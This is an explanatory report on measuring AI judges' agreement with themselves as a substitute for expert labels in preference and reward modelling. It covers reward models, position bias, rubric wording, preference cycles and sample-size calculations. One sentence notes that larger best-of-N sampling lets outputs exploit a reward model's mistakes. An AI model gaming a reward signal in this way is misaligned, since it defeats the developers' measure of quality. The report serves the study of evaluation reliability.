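# Using an AI judge's agreement with itself in place of expert labels in preference and reward modelling

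## Expert labels, AI judges and the idea of replacing one with the other

Developers tune large language models using judgements, made by people or other models, about which of two answers is better. A separate model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions guide the training. Bad judgements make the resulting system worse, so developers have tended to buy good ones from people with relevant training, who are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another. A cheaper way to check judgements is to give the same judge the same item more than once and see whether the verdicts match. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the main comparison between this test and checks by experts. It models human annotators and simulates how often they would agree with themselves, so applying its results to AI judges would require separate evidence.

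### From a labelled pair to a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which somebody has labelled as better. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a public safety dataset with 166,800 such comparisons. In a typical example from the paper, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Answer A gives a method, while answer B explains that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The labels mark A as unsafe, with moderate severity, and B as safe, more helpful and less harmful.

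The more helpful answer can also be the more harmful one. In another pair from the same dataset, about breaking into a government database, both answers are unsafe, but A is labelled more helpful and B less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, a question about how to become a serial killer, where the refusal is preferred for harmlessness and the complete, well-organised reply for helpfulness. An annotator who has to pick "the better answer" must decide alone which criterion matters more, and different annotators will decide differently. Both teams therefore collected separate labels for the two criteria.

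A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that B beats A is

$$P(y_B \succ y_A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_B)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_B) - r(x,y_A)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

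The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the lawyer answer 2.0 and the bribery answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives B a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of $-\log P$ over all labelled pairs, where $P$ is the probability of the answer labelled as better. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the label is right and 1.70 if it is wrong.

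A pair pulls on the scores with a strength of one minus $P$. A correct label on the bribery pair therefore pulls with a strength of 0.18, and a mistaken label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.82. At this stage of training, one mistaken label on an easy case cancels four or five correct ones, which is a good part of why developers worry about label quality.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, lists the main uses of a finished reward model. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers to existing prompts and the reward model ranks them, so that the best can serve as further training data. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each answer from the model being trained, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, without any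 training. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, but the labels matter just as much there.

A reward model can have a large effect on a language model's output. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a second model for harm, and used both in three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that their crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. A reward model's errors also affect the output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a larger N in best-of-N sampling can give worse results because it makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

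### What experts do, and why their work is hard to check

Companies hire experts either to label pairs or to check other people's labels. Ji and colleagues did both. They employed 28 full-time annotators who had experience labelling text for commercial language models (which is different from expertise in law or chemistry), and an eight-member quality team reviewed the work. In an earlier project by the same group, inspectors rechecked about 10% of the labels, and this became the main bottleneck. Adding inspectors helped little because each one had to talk frequently with the researchers. For the later dataset, the group used GPT-4 for the first check, on 20% of the labelled data. Batches with a pass rate of at least 80% went to the human team, which sampled 10% and required a pass rate of at least 85%. The researchers then sampled a final 5–10%.

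All these thresholds measure agreement with an inspector, so using them assumes that the inspector's verdict is correct. That assumption is doubtful for preference pairs. Liu and colleagues give examples in which they cannot say which answer is better, including a pair of competent short histories of the bed. Two annotators who read both carefully may well choose differently without either making a mistake.

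Published agreement rates suggest that such cases are common. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset from that earlier project, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a single answer was safe, but only 62.39% on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs. Judging each criterion separately helps a little. Dai and colleagues measured 69.00% agreement on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference.

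If two independent labels match on 69% of pairs, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a fresh label on at most about 81% of them. The helpfulness reward models that Dai and colleagues trained reached 74–78% on test pairs, which is not far from that limit. A good part of the remaining error may be sincere disagreement among labellers.

Ji and colleagues report higher figures, with 83.8% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers and 88.2% between the project manager and researchers. Their annotators saw labels and analyses from GPT-4 before deciding, which probably made their verdicts more alike. Even so, the project manager and the researchers disagreed on more than one item in ten. An inspector whose label differs from an annotator's cannot tell from that alone whether the annotator was careless or simply had a different view.

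Liu and colleagues explain why a finished model's test scores can't show whether any one annotator's labels were good. Companies pool each annotator's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data. They then run dozens of tests on the finished model, long after the labelling. Label quality still matters in the aggregate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that alignment gets worse as the share of wrong labels rises, and they put that share above 20% in many datasets.

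### AI judges and repeated judgement

An AI judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose between two. Developers use such judges in place of people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges evaluating finished systems, supplying the reward during training, and picking the best of several answers while a system is running. GPT-4's role in the safety dataset above is an early case of an AI judge taking over part of an expert's checking. Its verdicts matched the researchers' 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and one written set of rules.

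An AI judge must also be evaluated, usually by comparing its judgments with human labels. This brings back the cost and disagreement that the judge was supposed to remove. Self-consistency, a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same item more than once, avoids both because it can be measured without human annotators or known correct answers.

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. One cause is that language models normally draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same input can differ. Another is that many judges favour the answer in one position, either first or second. Showing the judge the same pair in reverse order, called an order swap, exposes this bias. Feng and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest judges in their 2025 comparison, failed to keep a consistent preference in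 nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

Asking the same question twice to check how carefully people answer is much older than language models. Survey designers often do it, as Liu and colleagues mention. A respondent who reads the questions will mostly give the same answer again, while one who ticks boxes at random will match on a yes-or-no question only half the time. Liu and colleagues apply this to preference labelling by adding duplicate pairs to an annotator's batch and counting the matches. They then use a statistical model to estimate from the count how carefully the annotator works.

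Wang and colleagues gave the idea a different purpose in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Instead of taking the single most likely chain of reasoning, they sampled several, discarded the reasoning and kept the final answer that came up most often. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the sampled answers, the majority vote is

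$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the $i$-th sample gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In a survey, the repeated answer is evidence about the respondent. Here it is evidence about the question.

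Voting works on such problems because, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer while mistakes tend to scatter. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are spread over a dozen different numbers. A preference pair with no ties has only one wrong answer, so all the mistakes agree. If a judge picks the better answer to a given pair with probability 0.6 on each independent try, a majority of five votes is right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

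The agreement rate does not reveal this, because two verdicts match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ in both cases. Similarly, a judge agrees with itself on 82% of repeats whether it is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and engineers distinguish between an instrument's reliability, which is how consistently it repeats its own readings, and its validity, which is how well those readings track what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but wrong, and one stuck at 70 kg is perfectly reliable but measures nothing. Repeated weighing will reveal a scale whose readings vary, but the owner needs a known weight to detect either of these other faults.

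An AI judge can agree with itself and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, found that high agreement between identical runs often masks severe position bias. For example, a judge that keeps choosing the first answer looks consistent until someone swaps the order. Swapping the order is therefore a better test than repeating the same run, but it would not catch a judge that always chooses the longer answer, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

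*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) deals more directly with judges that give consistent verdicts because they miss changes in quality. It tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and whether it changes when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that met a high bar on the first condition scored 0.945 there and only 0.319 on the second. Repeating the same judgement is relevant to the first condition but doesn't test the second.

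Papers on this subject use "validity" and "reliability" in different ways. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, treats a judge's validity as one component of its reliability. This report keeps the two separate, because the case for using self-consistency in place of expert labels depends on whether reliability can stand in for validity.

### Three uses of agreement

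Agreement can mislead, and how much that matters depends on how people use it. The mildest use is to assess a judge. A company repeats some items, computes the agreement rate and decides whether to keep, retrain or drop the judge. The individual labels don't change, and the company can still consider the agreement rate alongside other evidence. Feng and colleagues use consistency this way to compare AI judges without human labels.

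Paying annotators according to agreement is riskier, because those who know the rule can game it. Liu and colleagues study contracts that tie an annotator's wage to the measured agreement rate, in the hope of encouraging more careful work. But an annotator can also earn a high agreement rate by following a simple habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, while hardly reading the answers. Pay does not obviously influence an AI judge, so applying these results to one requires further argument.

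The most demanding use of a judge's self-agreement is to supply training labels. The majority vote on each item becomes a pseudo-label, a model-produced label that training treats as if a person had given it. If the judge makes a mistake consistently, the reward model learns it and passes it on to any system it trains. Training can also reward a model directly for being consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for doing much more of this, with a broad notion of consistency that covers paraphrases and logically related questions as well as exact repeats. But they recommend keeping an ordinary training objective with real data or rewards alongside the consistency objective, to prevent trivial solutions such as giving every question the same answer, which would be perfectly consistent.

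## Choosing which judgements to repeat and how to measure agreement

Assessing a judge, paying annotators and making training labels all start from a count of matching verdicts. The meaning of that count depends on what changed between verdicts. For example, a developer who suspects that wording sways a judge has to vary the wording, because repeating the same wording will never reveal its effect.

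### Sampling the same prompt again

The simplest repetition is to send a judge the same prompt twice, in separate conversations so that it cannot see its earlier verdict. If $v_i^{(1)}$ and $v_i^{(2)}$ are the two verdicts on item $i$, the test-retest agreement over $N$ items is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[v_i^{(1)} = v_i^{(2)}\big].$$

With more than two runs, $A$ is the average over all pairs of runs. A judge that prefers one answer in 18 of 20 runs agrees with itself on 154 of the 190 pairs, or 81%.

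Some matches are luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement $A_e$ that two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same overall proportions would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k q_k^{(1)} q_k^{(2)},$$

where $q_k^{(1)}$ and $q_k^{(2)}$ are the shares of verdict $k$ in the two runs. Suppose a judge labels 90% of answers "safe" in each run and the runs match on 85% of items. Chance alone would give 82%, so κ is only 0.17. With "safe" and "unsafe" equally common, the same 85% would give a κ of 0.70. The correction matters less for preference pairs if the developer shuffles the answers, because each label then wins about half the time and κ is close to $2A - 1$. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, list κ among the usual measures for comparing AI judges with people, but the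 formula works equally well for two runs of one judge.

The amount of randomness depends on a setting that the developer chooses, the sampling temperature $T$. A language model gives each possible next word $w$ a number $z_w$ and draws a word with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates the draws on the word with the highest logit, and at temperature 0 the model always picks that word. Suppose a judge answers with one word, A or B, and its logit for A is 1 higher than its logit for B. At $T=1$ it picks A 73% of the time and agrees with itself on 61% of repeats. Agreement rises to 69% at $T=0.7$, 79% at $T=0.5$ and 100% at $T=0$, although the judge's underlying preference for A stays the same. A deterministic judge always agrees with itself, so its perfect test-retest score is no evidence of its quality.

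Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much this matters in practice. The study is a pre-registered audit, with its hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each judge scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated scores by one judge on one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Sunkavalli then had judges rescore 125 essays at temperature 0, and found that the chosen temperature had caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. (The pre-registration covered this check only for the six cheapest judges. Sunkavalli extended it afterwards to all eleven that were still available.)

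Only one judge became fully deterministic at temperature 0, so the setting does not always remove all variation. It also barely changed the scores, which shifted by at most 9 points on average. The most severe judge averaged 189 points below the human reference at temperature 0.7 and was about as severe at 0. These results come from one single-author preprint on essay scoring, and preference verdicts may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason to report the temperature beside any test-retest figure.

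Repeating the same prompt at a moderate temperature is still useful because it identifies items on which the judge is close to undecided, but it can't detect a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Swapping the order

When using an order swap to measure position bias, a developer has to record which answer won, as opposed to which position. If $w_i^{AB}$ and $w_i^{BA}$ are the winning answers in the two orders, the position flip rate is

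$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[w_i^{AB} \neq w_i^{BA}\big].$$

Recording the position of the chosen answer instead of the answer itself would reverse the result. A judge that always picks the first answer would look perfectly consistent when the order is swapped, although its true flip rate is 100%.

Random variation also produces flips, so a flip rate mixes noise with bias. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability $p_1$ when A comes first and $p_2$ when it comes second. The flip rate for the pair is $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ if A comes first and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ if it comes second. Subtracting the average of these two from the flip rate leaves $(p_1-p_2)^2$, which is zero only if position has no effect. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the flip rate is 50%, same-order repeats disagree 34% of the time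 on average, and the remaining 16 points come from position. A developer who wants to separate noise from position bias therefore needs both same-order and swapped-order repeats.

Feng and colleagues tested both identical repeats and repeats with the two responses in swapped order. In a calibration exercise, they gave a judge 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that any one verdict would match the judge's most common verdict on that pair at least 97% of the time. Two identical runs would then agree on at least 94% of pairs. Swapping the order changed verdicts far more often. On 1,120 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time, Qwen3-4B 44.4% and Llama3-8B 76.2%. These judges could also declare a tie, and a tie in only one order counted as inconsistent. A judge picking evenly at random among the three verdicts would be inconsistent on two-thirds of pairs.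 Llama3-8B's rate was higher than that, which noise cannot explain, so position must have systematically affected its choices.

Lowering the temperature does not fix this. When Feng and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on closely matched answers stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%.

### Rewording the prompt or the rubric

A deterministic judge may still change its verdict when someone rephrases the instruction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, concludes that repeated samples at one prompt measure only the noise in generating a reply. A developer needs several phrasings to find out whether the judge's decisions depend on wording.

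It is hard to change a prompt's wording without changing the question. Choi and colleagues made three small edits to each judging prompt: spelling errors in five words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for some verbs and adjectives. They ran the judges at temperature 0. They excluded full rewrites and reordered rubrics because they think these create a new measuring instrument. That seems right, since a careful judge may have good reason to answer differently if one prompt asks which answer is more helpful and another asks which would help a beginner more.

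Even a rewording that should be harmless can have large effects. Sunkavalli gave the essay judges an independently written paraphrase of the scoring rubric and compared the order of the judges, from most lenient to most severe, under the two versions. Sunkavalli measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, and required at least 0.8. The Portuguese rubric passed with 0.89, but the English one, tested on a separate set of essays, failed with 0.56. Which judges count as strict on the English essays therefore depends partly on how the rubric is phrased.

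For preference verdicts, the agreement rate across phrasings is enough. For numerical scores, Choi and colleagues fit a statistical model in which each answer has a hidden quality and each version of the prompt maps that quality onto the scale differently. For every version, they compute how much the hidden quality varies among answers with the same score. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, is the standard deviation of this figure across versions divided by its mean, and they accept values below 0.1. A rewording that raised nearly every score by one point would hardly change $C_V$, because the same answers would still be grouped together, so it would be sensible to compare average scores as well.

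Choi and colleagues also report a marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between answers:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]},$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of answer $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. They treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that the model is not fit to be a judge. Zhu objects that the value also depends on which answers the judge happened to score. If they differ widely in quality, the numerator is large and almost any judge looks reliable.

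Zhu demonstrates the problem with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the items wrong. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, while the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. Sunkavalli's measure of repeatability when a judge averages $k$ scores, $\phi(k) = \sigma^2_{\text{essay}} / (\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k)$, has the same structure. Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays and $\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}$ the variance between repeats, so a more varied set of essays raises $\phi$ even if the judge is no better. Such coefficients can be meaningfully compared only between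 judges that scored the same material.

### Comparing all pairs among several answers

A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees a given pair and still contradict itself across pairs. For example, it may prefer answer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for tone. Detecting such a preference cycle requires having the judge compare at least three answers to the same question with each other.

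Feng and colleagues built their test suite, SAGE, around such comparisons. It has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. The judge compares each pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, as happens in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

Let $y_{ij}$ be the verdict when answer $i$ comes first and $j$ second, with 1 if $i$ wins, −1 if $j$ wins and 0 for a tie. Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the position flip rate within one question:

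$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}].$$

Weak Total Order Violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make the whole set fit some ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\mathrm{TOV} = \min_{O}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}\neq p_{ij}],$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. IPI counts each pair once. TOV runs over both orders, so it counts each pair twice.

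Suppose a judge compares each pair of four answers in both orders. It consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle, and it consistently prefers C to D. On the pairs A–D and B–D it picks whichever answer comes first, so its preference flips when the order is swapped.

| Pair | Winner in the listed order | Winner in reverse order | Count for IPI | Changes needed to fit A > B > C > D |
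|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | B | B | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | C | C | 0 | 2 |
| C, D | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | A | D | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | B | D | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 4 |

The IPI is 2/6, or 0.33. The TOV is 4, because no ranking requires fewer than four changes to the judge's verdicts. Any ranking contradicts at least one verdict on each of the two flipped pairs, which accounts for two changes. It must also reverse the judge's preference on at least one pair in the cycle, which adds two more because the judge gave that preference in both orders.

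Since every flipped pair adds at least 1 to TOV, the two measures overlap heavily. On the hard questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro had an IPI of 0.250, which is 3.75 flipped pairs out of 15, and a TOV of 4.08. Flips alone therefore account for 92% of its TOV, and the same calculation gives between 89% and 98% for all thirteen general-purpose judges in the comparison. Most of what TOV measures in these models is position bias and noise, and only the small remainder is a sign of contradictory rankings. (The paper's headline figure of nearly a quarter of difficult cases fits Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5-Chat was considerably worse, with an IPI of 0.436.)

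Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs. They had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, which lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore probably cause some of the inconsistency, though most of it remained.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, a different group from the one that modelled human annotators, use a measure that ignores flips and looks only for cycles. They draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison and leave out ties. A question has a conflict if someone could follow the arrows from an answer back to itself. The Conflict Detection Rate (CDR) is

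$$\mathrm{CDR} = \frac{\text{questions with at least one cycle}}{\text{all questions}} \times 100\%.$$

On the RewardBench 2 questions without ties, which have four answers each, the tested AI judges' pairwise preferences formed a cycle 4.9% of the time on average and 6.7% at most. A judge that decided all six pairs by coin toss would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, so these judges are far from random, although the cycle rate would rise with more answers per question. The rate also depends on the prompt. Four judging prompts for Qwen3-32B gave rates from 2.3% to 6.7%, but the prompts that produced more cycles were also more accurate.

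A judge can get a low CDR without judging well. The method uses one verdict per pair, so if the answers always appear in the same listed order, a judge that always chooses the first will produce a ranking without contradictions. So will a judge that always prefers the longer answer. A judge that calls every pair a tie will produce no arrows.

### Removing cycles before training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also propose Deconflicted Graph Rewards (DGR), a method for removing contradictions from a judge's verdicts during reinforcement learning. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and the system draws the verdicts as a graph of arrows. It then deletes the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. For up to ten answers, a computer can find this set by trying every possibility. Each answer's score is its remaining wins minus its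 remaining losses, and training reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

If the judge sees each pair of the four answers above only in the listed order, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Their scores, counted as wins minus losses, are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Deleting the arrow from C to A breaks the cycle and changes the scores to 2, 1, 0 and −3, so A now earns the largest reward. Deleting the arrow from A to B would also break the cycle, but would put B on top. Both deletions are equally small and the judge's verdicts give no reason to prefer either, so here DGR replaces a three-way tie with an arbitrary ranking. The method is better justified when a cycle runs through several answers and one verdict conflicts with many others.

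Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested DGR by training Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. DGR raised the model's score on Arena-Hard 2.0, which GPT-4.1 judged here, from 49.0 to 52.7. Training with ordinary win rates, which leave the cycles in, gave 51.4, and training with chess-style ratings gave 51.8. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, DGR scored 52.3 and win rates 51.8, but win rates did slightly better on a writing benchmark.

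They also compared ways of breaking the cycles. Deleting as few arrows as possible scored 52.7, deleting arrows at random 51.6, and reversing the offending arrows 51.0, compared with 51.2 when the cycles were left in. If these differences are real, the choice of arrows matters a good deal. But the differences are small, and each figure is the highest score from any training step in two runs, a method that favours chance high scores. The paper also gives identical DGR scores for two experiments that it describes as using different judging prompts, so at least one comparison may not have been made under matching conditions. Removing cycles may well help, but this evidence is too weak to show by how much.

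### Asking other models the same question

Self-consistency compares verdicts from the same judge, so a mismatch points to something unstable in that judge. Developers sometimes ask several models the same question and treat their agreement as a kind of consistency, but this measures agreement between judges. Two models can each repeat their own verdicts perfectly and still disagree on every item, or they can agree because they learned the same mistake from similar training data. Developers who use agreement between models as a training reward therefore also reward shared errors.

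Sunkavalli found that variation between repeats by the same judge made up 7.8% of the total variance in essay scores, while differences between judges made up about 32%. Half of that 32% arose because some judges were stricter overall, and most of the rest because they disagreed about particular essays. The average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart. Comparing models can reveal differences that resampling one judge can't, but it doesn't show which model is right.

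A new version of a model also has to count as a different judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions and found average shifts of 19 to 133 points. Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, so repeats collected months apart may not come from the same judge. Sunkavalli checked for this by rescoring the same twelve essays at intervals.

Feng and colleagues report an IPI of 0.332 for graduate students on hard questions, but they gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. This human baseline therefore measures agreement between people and is not directly comparable with an AI judge's consistency with itself.

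A panel of models can, however, act as a single judge. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong models, then swapped the order as usual. The panel's IPI on hard questions was 0.245, against 0.250 for its best member. Combining three weaker models improved the IPI from 0.415 to 0.400. These numbers do measure the panel's self-consistency, but the gains are small.

### Matching the repetition to the fault

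| What changes between verdicts | Measure | Fault it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the same prompt runs again | Test-retest agreement, Cohen's κ | Random variation, and items on which the judge is nearly undecided | Every repeated mistake; uninformative for a deterministic judge |
| The order of the two answers | Position flip rate, IPI | Preference for one position, mixed with random variation | Preference for length, style or anything else that moves with the answer |
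| The wording of the prompt or rubric | Agreement rate across phrasings, $C_V$, Kendall's τ | Dependence on incidental wording | Mistakes that survive every phrasing |
| The pair, until the judge has compared all answers | TOV, CDR | Contradictory rankings and shifting criteria | An orderly ranking that is wrong |
| The model | Agreement rate or κ between judges | Peculiarities of one model, such as unusual severity | Errors that the models share |
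| The date, with the model's name unchanged | Average score on a fixed set of items | An unannounced change of model | Faults that the old and new versions share |

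## How many repeated judgements are needed, compared with expert checks

A company that repeats five items and sees four matches has learned almost nothing about the annotator. Liu and colleagues calculate how many repeats, or how many expert checks, it takes to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one. Their calculation favours repeats by a wide margin, but that margin depends on how often careful people contradict themselves, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. It also depends on a description of carelessness that suits people better than language models.

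### A model of careful and careless judging

In the model, an annotator reads each preference pair carefully with probability $\eta$, called the commitment level. Otherwise the annotator guesses, choosing either answer with probability ½. Because $\eta$ is the same for every pair, the model does not cover annotators who skim only the long answers.

Careful readers can still disagree with one another. Let $p$ be the share of them who would prefer the first answer. An annotator from this population then chooses the first answer with probability

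$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac12 + \eta\left(p - \frac12\right).$$

Suppose an expert labels the same pair independently and prefers the first answer with probability $p_e$. Two independent choices with probabilities $\frac12 + a$ and $\frac12 + b$ match with probability $\frac12 + 2ab$, so the annotator and the expert agree with probability

$$\frac12 + 2\eta\left(p-\frac12\right)\left(p_e-\frac12\right) = \frac{1+c\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\frac12\right)\left(p_e-\frac12\right).$$

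Averaging over all pairs gives an agreement rate of $(1+\bar c\eta)/2$, where $\bar c$, the mean of $c$, is the signal strength of an expert check. $\bar c$ is 1 if every careful reader and the expert agree on every pair, and 0 if every pair splits the readers evenly. On a pair where 70% of careful readers prefer the first answer and the expert prefers it with probability 0.8, $c$ is 0.24. A fully careful annotator would match the expert on 62% of such pairs and a pure guesser on 50%, so a single check is weak evidence of which of the two the company has hired.

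For repeated judgements, Liu and colleagues assume that a guesser matches their own earlier verdict half the time, and that a careful annotator contradicts it with probability $\delta/2$. The agreement rate is then

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2} + \eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}.$$

The population share $p$ no longer appears because it describes differences between people, and here the same person judges both times. A pair that divides readers evenly is useless for an expert check, but an annotator with a settled view will still give the same answer twice. In this model, the whole advantage of self-consistency comes from not depending on $p$.

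### How the error shrinks

Both agreement rates have the form $(1+c\eta)/2$, with $c = \bar c$ for expert checks and $c = 1-\delta$ for repeats. If $\bar A$ is the share of matches among $n$ checked items, the natural estimate of the commitment level is

$$\hat\eta = \frac{2\bar A - 1}{c}, \qquad \text{with standard error} \quad \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2\eta^2}}{c\sqrt n}.$$

The estimate divides by $c$, so a weak signal magnifies the sampling error. For an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ and 100 checked items, the standard error from repeats is 0.06 when $\delta = 0.02$. The standard error from expert checks is 0.49 when $\bar c = 0.2$, which is too large to be useful for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

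Liu and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the match counts can escape this. For any estimator, the average error at the least favourable value of $\eta$ is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{|\bar c|\sqrt n} \ \text{ for expert checks and } \ \frac{1}{(1-\delta)\sqrt n} \ \text{ for repeats.}$$

"Of order" here means up to a constant factor. Halving the error takes four times as many items, and so does compensating for a signal half as strong. Self-consistency has the smaller lower bound when $1-\delta > \bar c$, meaning that careful annotators agree with themselves more reliably than they agree with the expert. Comparing the two lower bounds is enough to show which method is better here, because the simple estimate above already achieves the right order and its standard error falls as $c$ rises. Lower bounds alone would not normally be enough.

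The formula needs a value for $\delta$, but only the product $\eta(1-\delta)$ can be estimated from the match count. An agreement rate of 89.2% fits an annotator who judges 80% of items with care and almost never changes their mind ($\delta = 0.02$) as well as it fits one who judges every item with care but contradicts themselves on about one item in nine ($\delta = 0.216$). A company that assumed $\delta = 0.02$ for both would wrongly penalise the second annotator for carelessness.

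### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to separate annotators with $\eta = 0.8$ from those with $\eta = 1$, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The best test on the match count is a simple threshold. If the two agreement rates are $r_0$ and $r_1$, the normal approximation gives the number of items as

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left[\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0)}+\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)}\right]}{r_1-r_0}\right)^2,$$

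where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

With $\delta = 0.02$, the agreement rates for repeats are 0.892 and 0.99, and the formula gives about 50 repeats. The formula is only a rough approximation for rates this close to 1. An exact binomial calculation gives 57 repeats if the company fails anyone who contradicts themselves three or more times. For expert checks, assuming $\bar c = 0.2$, the agreement rates are 0.58 and 0.60, and the company needs about 6,500 checks.

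The squared ratio of the signal strengths accounts for only a factor of 24 in the gap. The rest arises because a fully careful annotator in this example hardly ever contradicts themselves, so a few mismatches are strong evidence of carelessness. The test gets harder if the company tolerates some carelessness. As an illustration, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty threshold of 0.80 and a target of 0.95. Distinguishing between those two levels would take about 120 repeated judgements or 11,700 expert checks.

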